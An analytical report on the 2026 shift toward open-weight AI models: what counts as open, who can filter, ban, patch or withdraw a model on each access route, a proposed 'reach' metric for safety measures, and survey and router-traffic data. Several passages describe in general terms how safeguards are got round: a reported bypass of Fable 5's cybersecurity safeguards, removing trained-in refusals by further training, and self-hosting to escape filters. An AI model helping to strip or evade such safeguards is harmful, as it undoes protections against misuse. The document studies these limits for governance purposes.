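# Developers' shift to open-weight AI models and the reach of safety measures

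## What open AI models are, and who can act on a model in use

A trained large language model is a very large file of numbers, called weights. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and change it. OpenAI and Anthropic keep their leading models closed, which means they keep the weights private and sell access through services they run or license. DeepSeek and Alibaba in China, along with some American and European developers, release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. In 2026, developers who build software on AI have been turning to open-weight models.

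Many of the safety measures AI companies rely on work only because a company stands between the user and the model. The company receives each request and can refuse it, close the user's account, or switch the model off. Anyone can serve an open-weight model, so no single company stands between it and all its users. The shift to open-weight models therefore raises the question of what happens to these measures.

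### Four things that people call open

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out that most models called "open source" are really open-weight, because their developers withhold the training code and datasets. It gives Meta's Llama models as an example. Meta publishes the weights and the code for running them, but not the training code, and attaches a restrictive licence.

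An open-source model in the strict sense has to meet a higher standard. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, released a definition for AI in October 2024. It requires that anyone be free to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, and to study, modify and share it. To make this possible, the developer must release the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and what the OSI calls data information. The data information must be detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. It includes where all the training data came from, how the developer selected, labelled and filtered it, and which parts others can download or buy. The developer need not publish the data itself. The OSI applies the same standard to the phrase "open source weights", so releasing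 weights under a permissive licence is not enough to qualify.

Some critics think even this standard is too lax. The security writer Bruce Schneier argues in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”* that training data is a neural network's source code, so a definition that lets developers withhold data makes no sense. The Open Source Initiative replies that its software definition never required full reproducibility either, only the conditions that make it possible, and that a stricter rule would leave open-source AI a tiny niche. One can also object that the standard is too strict, because a person who wants to change a finished model starts from its weights and some training code, and would hardly ever retrain it from scratch.

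The leading open releases fall short of the OSI's current standard. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) includes an August 2026 check of sixteen notable open releases, none of which came with the data recipe that the OSI requires. (Mozilla prints the ten points of the OSI's older software definition beside this result, but the data requirement comes from the OSI's AI definition.) The finding covers only those sixteen releases. Fully open models do exist, and the report's introduction describes a Swiss public consortium that released weights, data and training code together. Despite its title, the report counts a model as open if its weights are downloadable.

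The word "open" also applies to software that contains no model. An AI framework is software for building, running or connecting models; PyTorch and vLLM are well-known examples with open code. A firm can build its whole product on open frameworks and still send every request to a closed model. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), for instance, called Claude Fable 5, a closed model from Anthropic, through an open command-line program named llm. He could rewrite any line of the program's code, but that gave him no control over the model. Similarly, a harness is the software around a model that controls its input, memory and permitted actions. Users can change an open harness, but this doesn't let them change a closed model used with it.

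Licences set terms for using open models, but they don't put a company between the user and the model. Toscano (2025), in *State of the Source at ATO 2025*, examined about 20,000 models on Hugging Face, the best-known model hub (a site that stores and distributes weights), and found that nearly 60% of those labelled "open" had no licence. Licences that developers write themselves often restrict use. Alibaba's Qwen licence limits products with more than 100 million active users, and Meta's licence for Llama 4 excludes use within the EU. Such restrictions can be hard to enforce. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, cite allegations that Llama models served Chinese military purposes despite an explicit prohibition. Lawyers also disagree about whether copyright covers weights, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に 「最高性能のオープンモデルはほぼ中国発」の理由* (2026), a Japanese account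 of an analysis by the research firm RedMonk.

Özcan and colleagues conclude that technical access to the weights is a more pressing concern for governance than the legal terms. That seems right here, because publishing the weights changes who can act on a model in use. Full disclosure of training data would help outsiders audit a model, and its absence is a real loss, but disclosure would not let anyone refuse a request.

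### One request, four routes

Suppose a programmer's tool sends a model a program's code and asks it to find security flaws. The request can take any of four routes.

| Route | Who sees the request | Who can change the model |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own service | The developer, and any cloud company that it licenses | The developer |
| An inference host | The host | The host |
| A router | The router, then whichever company runs the model | The company that runs the model |
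| Self-hosting | The user | The user |

A request to the developer's own service arrives under an account, and software may screen the request before the model answers and the answer before it is sent. Developers can also offer a model on other companies' servers. Anthropic offers Fable 5 through Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 after US lifts export controls* (2026). Some closed developers let customers fine-tune a model (train it further to change its behaviour), but the customer does this through the company's interface and never holds the weights. Developers of open-weight models run services too. DeepSeek can screen requests to its own service just as Anthropic can, but a customer who dislikes DeepSeek's screening can use the same model elsewhere.

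An inference host is a company that runs a model on its own servers and sells access to it. Any company with servers can do this once the weights are public, as the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* notes. Hosts range from Amazon and Microsoft to specialists such as Together AI and Fireworks. The programmer's request goes to the host and never reaches the company that trained the model. The host can add filters, fine-tune the weights or stop offering the model. If the original developer finds a flaw and publishes corrected weights, each host decides whether to install them. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers of open-weight models cannot guarantee that anyone adopts an update.

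Routers such as OpenRouter and Vercel AI Gateway pass requests on to many models and hosts. A router doesn't hold the weights, so it can't alter them, but it can refuse an account, stop listing a model or choose which host handles a request. Routers carry requests for both open-weight and closed models. A request for a closed model still goes to a service that the model's developer runs or licenses, and passes through that service's filters. But the developer may know less about who sent the request, because it can arrive under the router's account without the programmer's identity.

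Programmers who self-host run the weights on hardware they own or rent. Nobody else needs to see their requests, which is a large part of the appeal for people with sensitive data. If they rent the hardware, the cloud company knows who pays and how many chips are busy, but it does not normally read prompts. Model size limits self-hosting. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) notes that some open-weight models run on a personal device while others need specialised hardware, and @IT calls it impractical to run Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, one of the strongest, on a local machine. People who want the most capable open-weight models therefore have a practical reason to use a hosting company, which can still act on the model in use.

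Hugging Face, the model hub, handles the download but has no part in later requests to the model. It can take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues judge to be a significant barrier to casual misusers, but it cannot recall the copies that people already have.

### What a closed developer can do after release

The developer of a closed model keeps several powers once the model is on sale:

- It can filter inputs and outputs, usually with a separate and smaller model (a classifier) that looks for forbidden content.
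- It can monitor accounts, and so notice a pattern across many requests that look harmless one at a time.
- It can ban users, or admit only those it has vetted. Anthropic offers Claude Mythos 5 only to a limited number of vetted US organisations in cybersecurity and critical infrastructure.
- It can patch, either by retraining the model or by changing the software around it, and every customer gets the change at once.
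- It can withdraw the model altogether.

Anthropic used most of these within one month in 2026. It launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Three days later the US government, which had learned of a way round some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals. The order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026), so it suspended both models for everyone. Willison was sending Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute that evening. His log shows a reply at 9:57 pm and, at 9:59 pm, an error message telling him to use an older model, a little over four and a half hours after the order arrived.

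Anthropic made the repair by adding a classifier for prompts linked to the reported technique, without changing the model itself. The system now blocks such prompts and sends them to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic says this stops the technique in more than 99% of test cases, according to The Tech Portal. Access returned on 1 July.

Two details suggest the episode was not a simple success. A company can sort users only by what it knows about them, and an order aimed at foreign nationals also shut out Americans. Anthropic also said that other models could find the same software flaws, including Kimi K2.7, from Moonshot AI's line of open-weight models. No order could have switched that model off everywhere. Hosts within a government's jurisdiction might have complied, but copies on other people's machines could have kept running.

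Filters also hinder defenders. According to @IT, when Hugging Face came under attack in 2026, it asked closed models for help, but their safeguards blocked the requests, so it turned to GLM, an open-weight model from China's Zhipu AI. GLM was useful because Hugging Face could use it without going through another company.

### Reach

These cases suggest a quantity worth defining. The reach of a safety measure is the share of a model's use that passes through a party able to apply it:

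reach = use that passes through parties able to apply the measure ÷ all use of the model

For a closed model, the developer's filters have a reach close to 100%. The main exception would be theft of the weights, and Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case as of December 2025. For an open-weight model, reach depends on how users access the model. Suppose that out of 1,000 requests, 300 go to the developer's service, 500 to other hosts and 200 to self-hosted copies. A filter that only the developer can run has a reach of 30%. If the other hosts can run it too, the reach rises to 80%, because the remaining 200 requests pass through nobody but the user.

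Reach is defined by the ability to act, so it can be high even if hosts filter nothing. It also doesn't weight requests by the harm they could do. Someone intent on misuse has a strong reason to self-host, so a measure that reaches 80% of all requests may reach a much smaller share of the dangerous ones. Reach also changes as people respond. If every host dropped the imaginary model tomorrow, some of those 500 requests would move to private copies.

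Some safeguards, such as training a model to refuse certain requests, are built into the weights. They come with every copy and work without a company operating them, but anyone who has the weights can try to remove them with further training.

### What "overtaking" can count

Estimating the reach of safety measures requires knowing how much people use open-weight models and by which routes. Claims that these models have overtaken closed ones are based on at least five different counts, which can give conflicting results at the same time.

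In May 2026, the research firm SlashData and Mozilla surveyed developers who add AI functions to their applications (SlashData, 2026). The survey counts developers who use both open and closed models in both totals, so the two shares can add up to more than 100%. It also counts an experiment on a laptop as use, so SlashData reports separately on models that developers run in production, where real customers depend on them.

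Traffic records count requests or tokens. Companies measure and bill model use in tokens, which are units of text, often parts of words. A short question may take a few dozen tokens, while a coding agent that rereads a large program at every step can use millions, so token counts give great weight to a few heavy automated users. Mozilla publishes separate rankings by requests and by tokens for OpenRouter, and labels the request figures "routed traffic only". Headlines tend to omit such labels. For example, *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026) reports on tokens that passed through one router, Vercel's.

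Download counts don't measure use, because one copy on a host's servers may answer millions of requests while another may never run. Spending tends to understate open-weight models' share of use, because they are usually cheaper. If two models handle equal numbers of tokens and one costs a fifth as much per token, it has half the use but a sixth of the spending. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) points out such a gap between open models' share of tokens and their share of revenue. People who self-host pay for hardware and electricity, so their use does not appear in token sales.

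The counts also cover different routes. A router's records include only requests that the router and the company behind it could have acted on. They leave out self-hosting, where safety measures have the least reach, and direct purchases from closed developers, where they have the most. Download counts include copies bound for private machines but cannot show which copies are ever used.

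## Surveys of developers and companies

The best survey evidence that developers favour open models comes from the May 2026 poll by SlashData and Mozilla. Of its 1,494 respondents worldwide, 79% use open models and 71% use closed ones, according to SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%*. Half use both kinds, 29% use only open models and 21% use only closed ones.

These figures cover the models that developers build into products, not the assistants they use to write code. A programmer who builds a customer-service tool on Qwen and writes all its code with Claude would count as using only open models. Using an assistant is also more common than adding AI to a product. In a separate survey of professional developers from the first quarter of 2026, described in SlashData's *Progression of how developers engage with AI*, 53% put coding questions to a chatbot, while 32% added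 AI to applications. The 79% is therefore a share of a minority of developers.

### From use to production

Among developers who use open models, 51% run them in production, compared with 63% of those who use closed models. Closed models are also slightly ahead at the pilot stage, 65% to 60%.

Because each percentage covers only the users of that kind of model, a fair comparison has to go back to the whole sample:

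open models in production: 0.79 × 0.51 ≈ 0.40

closed models in production: 0.71 × 0.63 ≈ 0.45

Open models lead closed ones by eight points in use, but that lead disappears when only production use is counted. About 600 of the 1,494 developers have an open model in production, and about 670 have a closed one. This gap of four or five points is not much larger than the sampling error expected in a survey of this size, so closed models are not clearly ahead.

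Among developers at large enterprises who already use closed models, 73% use them in production. The equivalent figure for open models is 57%. Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* misreports these figures as the shares of large enterprises that have adopted each kind of model.

The breakdown by company size covers 954 professional developers. At businesses with 2 to 50 employees, 54% of those who use closed models run them in production, and 53% of those who use open models do the same. At companies with more than 1,000 employees, the rates are 73% for closed models and 57% for open models. Because the 954 developers are spread over several size groups, the four-point rise for open models could be noise, but the 19-point rise for closed models is too large for that.

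Large enterprises get more closed models into production than smaller companies do, but not more open ones. SlashData argues that if money or expertise were the obstacle, large enterprises would be ahead with open models too, so the trouble must lie in the software and services around them: hosting, serving, upgrades and version control. This is plausible, but large companies may also just prefer to buy from a vendor. Mozilla lists, among the remaining advantages of closed models, that their vendors package security audits, compliance with American health-privacy rules and a promise not to retain data. If legal departments at large companies want those assurances from a supplier, the pattern would be the same even if the tooling for open models were excellent.

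The obstacles developers name give some support to SlashData's reading. In Mozilla's breakdown, 27% cite high infrastructure or computing costs, 26% security, privacy or compliance, 24% maintenance and updates, 23% the complexity of deployment, hosting or scaling, and 22% a lack of specialised support. Only 17% say the models don't perform well enough, and 12% report no major challenge.

The answers come from 1,411 developers, and only about 1,180 of the sample use open models now, so the group probably includes former users. This makes it less likely that the survey missed complaints from people who left because they found open models too weak. Mozilla also compares developers who gave up on open models with those who stayed. Both groups mention cost and compliance about equally often, but those who left more often name operational problems.

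Regional differences fit the same pattern. Adoption of open models reaches 89% in both Greater China and the rest of East Asia. South America and Western Europe are the only regions where closed models have more users, and they are also where developers complain most about deployment (30% and 27%) and maintenance (31% and 27%). In East Asia outside Greater China, only 11% mention deployment. This is a correlation across eight regions, two of them with very small samples, and differences of a few points mean little, but the gap between 30% and 11% is harder to dismiss. Mozilla's claim that every region names the same blockers is too strong, since 39% of developers in South Asia cite security, privacy or compliance, compared with only 18% in Greater China.

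Both sponsors have something to gain from the tooling explanation. Mozilla campaigns for open models and used its July 2026 announcement of the results to call for investment in their infrastructure and tools. SlashData sells research to technology companies, including the tooling vendors it recommends the finding to. Neither had much reason to publicize that open models trail in production, so that result is more credible than if a closed developer had paid for it.

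### A lead that was already there

In SlashData's first-quarter survey, open models already led closed ones by 67% to 51% among professional developers who add AI to applications, so the survey does not show open models overtaking closed ones. The closed share had risen from 43% in the third quarter of 2024, and SlashData described proprietary models as gaining ground.

The two 2026 surveys are a shaky basis for concluding that the lead of open models halved within months, from 16 points to 8. The first-quarter figures cover only professionals, while the May sample is broader. The answer options also seem to have differed. In the first quarter, 21% of developers said they used models that they or their team had built, down from 25% in 2024. The May survey classifies every respondent as using open models only, closed models only or both, which leaves no category for developers who use only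 models built in-house. Leaving them out would raise the shares for both open and closed models even if nobody changed models. This probably can't account for a 20-point jump in the use of closed models, but it makes the size of any real change impossible to determine.

The direction of the change in the closed share between 2024 and early 2026 still holds, since those figures come from the same series. More developers were adding closed models when open ones were already popular. This fits a market in which developers use both kinds of model better than one in which they switch from one kind to the other.

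### What executives say and what they plan

Company surveys mostly question people who approve budgets. An early example, McKinsey's *Open source technology in the age of AI*, was a joint study with the Mozilla Foundation and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation. It surveyed more than 700 technology leaders and senior developers in 41 countries, and its results describe the position at about the start of 2025. Of the respondents, 63% said their organisation used an open source AI model, and in the technology industry 72% did. Some 60% said open tools cost less to implement and 46% said they cost less to maintain, while 48% said proprietary tools brought quicker returns. About three-quarters (76%) expected to use more open source AI technology over the next several years.

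McKinsey advises companies on adopting AI, and the Mozilla Foundation is committed to openness. A more practical problem is that "open source AI technology" includes tools and datasets, so the 76% is not a forecast about models alone.

Expectations are a weak guide in any case. Computer Weekly's *Execs shy away from open models and open source AI* reports on an earlier poll by the consultancy Capgemini of 1,607 executives at companies with revenue of at least $1 billion. A significant number preferred proprietary AI for its support and security. In November 2026, Capgemini published a survey of 500 executives at companies of similar size in ten countries, and nearly six in ten planned to increase their use of open-weight models over the following year. Marchandon attributes the change to cost in *Most large firms plan higher open-weight AI use to cap bills*. In the later survey, 59% of executives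 said that AI spending had significantly exceeded budget or expectations, by 24% on average. Half said that they would keep closed models for tasks complex enough to justify the price.

The two Capgemini polls asked about different things, so they aren't evidence of a reversal. An executive can prefer closed models, dislike what they cost, and plan to move simpler tasks to other models. Capgemini earns money by building AI into its clients' systems, so it benefits when executives want to change those systems, but it has no obvious stake in which models they choose.

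Surveys by investors in AI companies tend to favor closed models more. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which owns part of OpenAI, surveys technology chiefs at 100 of the world's 2,000 largest companies each year. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) concludes from the January 2026 round that a small group of dominant suppliers is pulling further ahead, despite predictions that many rivals would make the market more even. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI, but Anthropic is gaining fast*, more than a third of the companies prefer proprietary models, and that share is growing. Their reasons are faster improvement, a shortage of in-house talent and worries about data security. The Decoder concludes that the open-source revolution has not reached large companies, though those that prefer proprietary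 models are still a minority and 81% of the companies use at least three model families.

The results differ for smaller firms. *What 375 AI Builders Actually Ship* (Tunguz, 2025) presents a survey by the venture firm Theory Ventures in which 70% of teams use open source models. However, the post's figures are inconsistent. The 70% combines the 48% of teams that are "mostly open" with the 22% that are entirely open, but the post also puts purely proprietary teams at just 11%, which would mean that 89% use an open model somewhere. The chart's description gives a third figure of 350 teams out of 413, or 85%. By any of these figures, most of the builders use open models, which agrees with SlashData.

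Payment records suggest that some of this adoption may be shallow. Econ Lab's *4 charts on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026) used records from Ramp, a company that handles corporate spending. It found that in June 2026 only 5.8% of the AI-buying businesses in those records paid a platform serving many models, and 96.4% of that group also paid OpenAI or Anthropic. The records would not show models that a company downloads and runs itself.

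### The open share of company workloads

These figures don't measure how much work open models do, which can be a small share even when most companies use them. For example, if 63 out of 100 companies of equal size each gave an open model a fifth of their work, open models would handle about 13% of the total.

The longest series of estimates of that share comes from Menlo Ventures (2025), a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic and OpenRouter. It asked decision-makers what proportion of their AI workloads ran on each model and gave larger users more weight. The firm's estimate for open source models was 19% in its November 2024 report, 13% in its mid-2025 update and 11% in its December 2025 report, *2025* (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025). The estimate returned to 19% in the latest edition, *2026* (Menlo Ventures, 2026), published on 3 November.

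| Report | Respondents | Open share | What the share measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 150 technical leaders at enterprises and startups | 13% | Production workloads |
| December 2025 | 495 decision-makers at US enterprises | 11% | Spending, estimated from production use |
| November 2026 | About 400 decision-makers at US enterprises | 19% | Tokens |

The last column gives a reason not to treat these points as a single trend. In December 2025 the firm described its market shares as approximations of dollars spent. A year later it treated 11% as open models' share of tokens in September 2025 and gave 6% as their share of spending. The decline during 2025 also coincided with a change from a mixed sample to enterprises only. Still, the decline came in the year that three-quarters of McKinsey's respondents expected to use more open technology, and it is a reason to treat Capgemini's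 forecast with some caution.

The change within the 2026 edition is on firmer ground, because its before and after figures use the same measure. 岳 (2026), in *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*, an account in China's National Business Daily, gives the details. Between September 2025 and September 2026 the open share of tokens rose from 11% to 19%, while the open share of spending fell from 6% to 4%. The average price of open models had dropped to about $0.13 per million tokens, roughly a third of its earlier level, against about $0.70 for closed models. The numbers are at least consistent with one another:

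(0.19 × 0.13) ÷ (0.19 × 0.13 + 0.81 × 0.70) ≈ 0.04

Enterprises' use of closed models also grew, by 12.1-fold in the year compared with 22.5-fold for open models, according to 观察者网's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026), another Chinese account of the same findings.

The origin of the open models changed much more than their share did. At the end of 2025, Tully and colleagues found that Chinese models accounted for 1% of enterprise use, or about a tenth of the open portion, and that Meta's Llama was still the most widely used open model. By September 2026, Chinese models accounted for 89% of enterprise spending on open models. Moonshot AI's Kimi alone accounted for 61%, and Llama for 7%. These figures group spending by the model used, and a company that pays an American host to run Kimi may pay Moonshot little or nothing. The headline in 观察者网 may therefore be wrong to describe the 89% as money paid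 to Chinese AI. Open models also received only a little under 4% of all enterprise spending on models.

Menlo Ventures has an interest in the outcome, since the same report gives Anthropic 55% of enterprise spending on model access, up from 40%. The polling company Morning Consult carried out the 2026 survey, which makes it more credible, but Menlo's market estimates have also drawn on its own modelling and on reported company finances, so using an outside pollster does not make them independent. Menlo also has a stake in OpenRouter, but OpenRouter sells access to both open and closed models, so the direction of any bias there is less clear. The rise from 11% to 19% is the report's least flattering finding for Anthropic, and perhaps the easiest to believe for that reason. It is still far below the 72% of September traffic on OpenRouter that Marchandon quotes from Capgemini. The two figures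 cover different populations, large American companies and a router's customers, and neither represents developers in general.

### Meaning, volume and sensitive work

All these numbers depend on what respondents took "open" to mean, which may differ from Mozilla's definition. Someone who calls a closed model through an open framework might tick "open", while someone who rents Llama from Amazon might tick "closed" because they think of it as an Amazon product. The first mistake would overstate the use of open models and the second would understate it, and neither can be detected from the results.

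The developer survey doesn't measure how heavily models are used. Its closest measure is the number of use cases, with developers applying open models to 5.1 kinds of task on average and closed models to 4.6. This counts a summariser that someone runs once a week the same as a support system that answers a million customers. The enterprise estimates weight by company size, but this only partly solves the problem because it relies on executives knowing how their workloads divide, and many will be guessing.

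The totals also don't show which models are used for sensitive work. Privacy concerns can lead companies to either open-weight or closed models. Companies are usually assumed to give private data to open-weight models because they can run them on machines they control, and Mozilla reports that cost and privacy are developers' leading reasons for choosing a model. But the technology chiefs in the Andreessen Horowitz survey gave data security as a reason to prefer closed models. Two hospitals worried about patient records could choose differently if one trusted its own servers and the other trusted a supplier's contract. The surveys also leave out use by people who intend harm, which matters most for safety, because surveys of professional developers and company executives are unlikely to reach them.

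The headline shares also combine self-hosting with access through a host. A developer who buys access to an open-weight model from a host has no servers to maintain, so the many complaints about infrastructure, hosting and upgrades suggest that a good number of respondents run the weights themselves, or tried to.

观察者网 reports from the 2026 enterprise survey that the share of AI builders who train models further rose from 6% to 10% in a year, and that 91% of those builders rely on outside partners to do it. So in most of these projects, a second company helps change the model and could test the result before anyone uses it.

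## Records of routed traffic and spending

Routers record model use directly, while surveys rely on self-reports. For each request, OpenRouter logs the time, the model, the company that ran it, the number of tokens in the prompt and the answer, and whether the model called a tool (an outside program, such as a web search). These logs show open-weight models' share of requests and tokens. Multiplying the tokens by their prices gives the models' share of spending.

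Published rankings usually group this traffic by model or by the laboratory that trained it, so they don't show which companies received the requests. OpenRouter chooses among competing hosts by price and availability unless the customer names one, as 一色 explains in *OpenRouterの利用量が1年で20倍超 今も加速する「AI共通API」について私たちが知るべきこと* (2026), a Japanese guide to the service. More than 40 companies serve OpenRouter's most popular model, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash 1017, according to DonanımHaber's *Yapay zekâ pazarında Çin rüzgarı sürüyor*, a Turkish news report.

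### The 2025 study of OpenRouter

In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, mainly from the thirteen months to November 2025. They work at OpenRouter and Andreessen Horowitz. They had access only to records about the prompts and answers, not to the text itself. They use "open source" to mean open-weight, counting any model whose weights were public.

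Closed models handled most of the tokens, but open-weight models reached about a third by late 2025. Chinese open-weight models rose fastest, from as little as 1.2% of a week's tokens in late 2024 to nearly 30% in some weeks of 2025. They averaged 13.0% of tokens over the year, while open-weight models from elsewhere averaged 13.7%.

Use of open-weight models jumped when developers released strong models such as DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, and it stayed high after the launch weeks. Aubakirova and colleagues infer that customers had put the models into production. This inference is uncertain because roleplay, much of it games and interactive fiction, made up about 52% of open-weight tokens, and hobbyists who talk to a character every night also produce steady traffic. Programming came second, at 15–20%. These proportions come from a sample of about 0.25% of prompts, from customers who had agreed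 to share data for a discount. The classifier used to categorize them read at most the first 1,000 characters.

The authors suggest that open-weight models attract roleplay partly because content filters constrain them less. If so, some of the early shift came from people avoiding a safety measure, though wanting an unfiltered story is very different from wanting to do harm. The records don't show why people chose these models.

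The study put the equilibrium between open and closed models at roughly 30%. It lasted a few months.

### OpenRouter in 2026

*OSS models decisively overtook Proprietary models in market share* compiles the daily token counts that OpenRouter publishes. In its data, closed models led by 60% to 40% in March 2026, and open models led by the same margin by mid-June. Closed models' token counts also grew over those months, but more slowly.

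The compilation covers the ten laboratories with the most traffic, which together handled about 6 trillion tokens a day, or 42 trillion a week. NDTV Profit's *DeepSeek To MiniMax* gives 47.1 trillion for the whole platform in the week to 15 June. The other laboratories therefore handled roughly a tenth of the traffic, too little to reverse the result even if all their models were closed.

The lead then grew. In Mozilla's August rankings, eight of the top ten models by tokens were open-weight, and DeepSeek ranked first by requests. The top seven by tokens were all open-weight, according to NeuronFeed's summary of Mozilla's report, *Open weight AI models capture majority of production tokens*. Capgemini's 72% for September continues the rise, although these sources do not all count the same way.

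The available reports for October and November mostly compare Chinese models with American ones. In the week of 5–11 October, Chinese laboratories received about 48% of requests on OpenRouter, while OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together received 40.3%, according to The Dong-Ilbo's *Chinese AI firms challenge U.S. rivals on price* (2026). DeepSeek led with 24.5%, followed by OpenAI with 18.6% and Google with 17.8%.

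The token figures for the same week look far more lopsided. Global Times' *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* gives 86.7 trillion tokens for Chinese models and 19.0 trillion for American ones, a ratio of more than four to one. Together they cover only 61% of the 172 trillion tokens OpenRouter processed that week.

The likely explanation is in Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). It describes the nine leading models in a November week, six Chinese and three American, and gives a combined volume for each group. The October sums also fit a count of nine models. Similar gaps appear in Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026), which covers September, and in Global Times' *DeepSeek’s V4.1-Flash-1017 model tops global weekly usage rankings*, which covers late October.

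| Week in 2026 | All tokens (trillions) | Chinese sum | American sum | Traffic in neither sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7–13 September | 127 | 61.2 | 21.8 | 35% |
| 5–11 October | 172 | 86.7 | 19.0 | 39% |
| 19–25 October | 188 | 93.5 | 22.5 | 38% |
| 16–22 November | 210 | 111.2 | 19.2 | 38% |

The token totals cover only the leading models, so they leave out any American models among the rest, which receive more than a third of the traffic. That omission seems to matter, since three American companies account for 40% of requests. The totals strongly support the claim that a few Chinese models are very popular on OpenRouter, but they are weak evidence of a four-to-one lead across the platform.

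Chinese origin is also only a rough indicator that a model's weights are open. OpenAI, Google and Nvidia publish the weights of some models, and some Chinese laboratories keep certain models closed. In the 2025 study, about half of the tokens sent to open-weight models went to models from outside China.

Yicai Global reported that one DeepSeek model handled 65 trillion tokens in the week to 22 November. DonanımHaber later reported that the same model handled 100 trillion tokens in a week, more than the next nine models combined, and that Chinese models accounted for about two-thirds of OpenRouter's traffic. It also reported that use of Tencent's model, which ranked second, had grown by 47% in one week. Usage can change so quickly that a single week's figures are weak evidence of a trend.

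### Tokens and dollars at Vercel

Vercel, a company that hosts web applications, publishes a monthly index of traffic through its router, AI Gateway. Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) reports that the open-weight share of tokens rose from 11% in April to 29% in June. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) gives a share of 36% for July. Kitson reports that open-weight models accounted for 56% of tokens and 14% of spending in August.

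The shares of tokens and spending together imply a difference in price. In June, open-weight models handled 29% of tokens for just under 4% of spending. Out of every 100 tokens and 100 dollars, that is 29 tokens for 4 dollars, which leaves 71 tokens for 96 dollars:

price of other tokens ÷ price of open-weight tokens = (96/71) ÷ (4/29) ≈ 1.35 ÷ 0.14 ≈ 10

The rest of the traffic therefore cost about ten times as much per token as open-weight traffic. Vercel says open-weight tokens cost about a tenth of the gateway's average, but that average includes open-weight tokens, and the ratio to it is 4/29, or about a seventh. The last column of this table repeats the calculation for each month.

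| Month in 2026 | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending | Price of other tokens relative to open-weight ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 11% | under 4% | 3 times or more |
| June | 29% | just under 4% | about 10 times |
| July | 36% | 8.6% | about 6 times |
| August | 56% | 14% | about 8 times |

The ratio fell in July because customers started using more expensive open-weight models. Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM 5.2 cost more than eleven times as much per token as DeepSeek's models, and models from these two developers accounted for over 90% of the growth in open-weight spending.

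None of these ratios compares prices for the same job, because customers send different work to different models. Vercel also values every request at the developer's published list price, which may be far from what customers pay. DeepSeek's list price for input starts at 15 cents per million tokens, according to The Dong-A Ilbo. On OpenRouter, the effective input price of V4.1 Flash 1017 was under one cent, DonanımHaber reports, because hosts compete and charge little for text they have recently processed. Large customers of closed developers may also get discounts, so the ratio of actual payments could be higher or lower than ten.

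Codesota's *OpenRouter trends* (2026) shows a similar split on the other router. In the four weeks to mid-April, Anthropic had 12.3% of OpenRouter's tokens and an estimated 46.3% of spending, while Alibaba's Qwen had 12.7% of tokens and an estimated 4.6% of spending. Codesota, too, estimates spending from prices rather than payment records.

The August figure may not be strictly comparable with Vercel's earlier figures. Kitson gives the April share as 13%, but Vercel's July and August editions give 11%. In those editions, Vercel counted only four laboratories that serve their own models: DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai. A broader count would raise the share every month, so part of the rise from 36% to 56% could come from a change of method. Daily readings suggest most of the rise is real. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* gives 28.4% for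 24 June and a record 62% for 22 August. If Vercel counted both days the same way, the share more than doubled in two months.

A large share of tokens can come from a small share of customers. In June, only about one in eight enterprise customers of Vercel's gateway ran an open-weight model in production, even though Vercel counted open-weight models more broadly for this figure, including models such as Qwen and Gemma regardless of which company served them.

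### How use responds to price

Aubakirova and colleagues found little sign in 2025 that customers flocked to the cheapest models, despite the large differences in price. They plotted the price of each model on OpenRouter against its use, and the trend line was nearly flat. A price 10% lower went with only about 0.5–0.7% more use, which is a price elasticity of demand of 0.05–0.07.

The line probably understates how much customers care about price, because it compares different models and the expensive ones are often better. If an excellent model costs ten times as much as a mediocre one and gets the same amount of use, the line is flat, but customers might still leave the excellent model if its price doubled.

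OpenRouter's own research from November 2026 points the other way. Between the weeks of 5 January and 16 November, the use of paid tokens rose 44-fold and spending 7.6-fold, while the average price per token fell by 83%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026). The reported elasticity was 5.5 in the second quarter and 1.2 in the fourth. These figures seem to set the growth of use against the fall in the average price, since the same calculation over the whole period gives a value between them:

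ln 44 ÷ ln (1 ÷ 0.17) ≈ 3.78 ÷ 1.77 ≈ 2.1

Such a measure attributes all the growth in use to falling prices, including growth that would have happened anyway. It also treats the average price as outside customers' control, though their choice of models partly determines it. In July, the average price per token on Vercel's gateway fell by 13.6% as customers moved to cheaper models. Vercel calculates that it would have stayed about flat had they kept June's mix.

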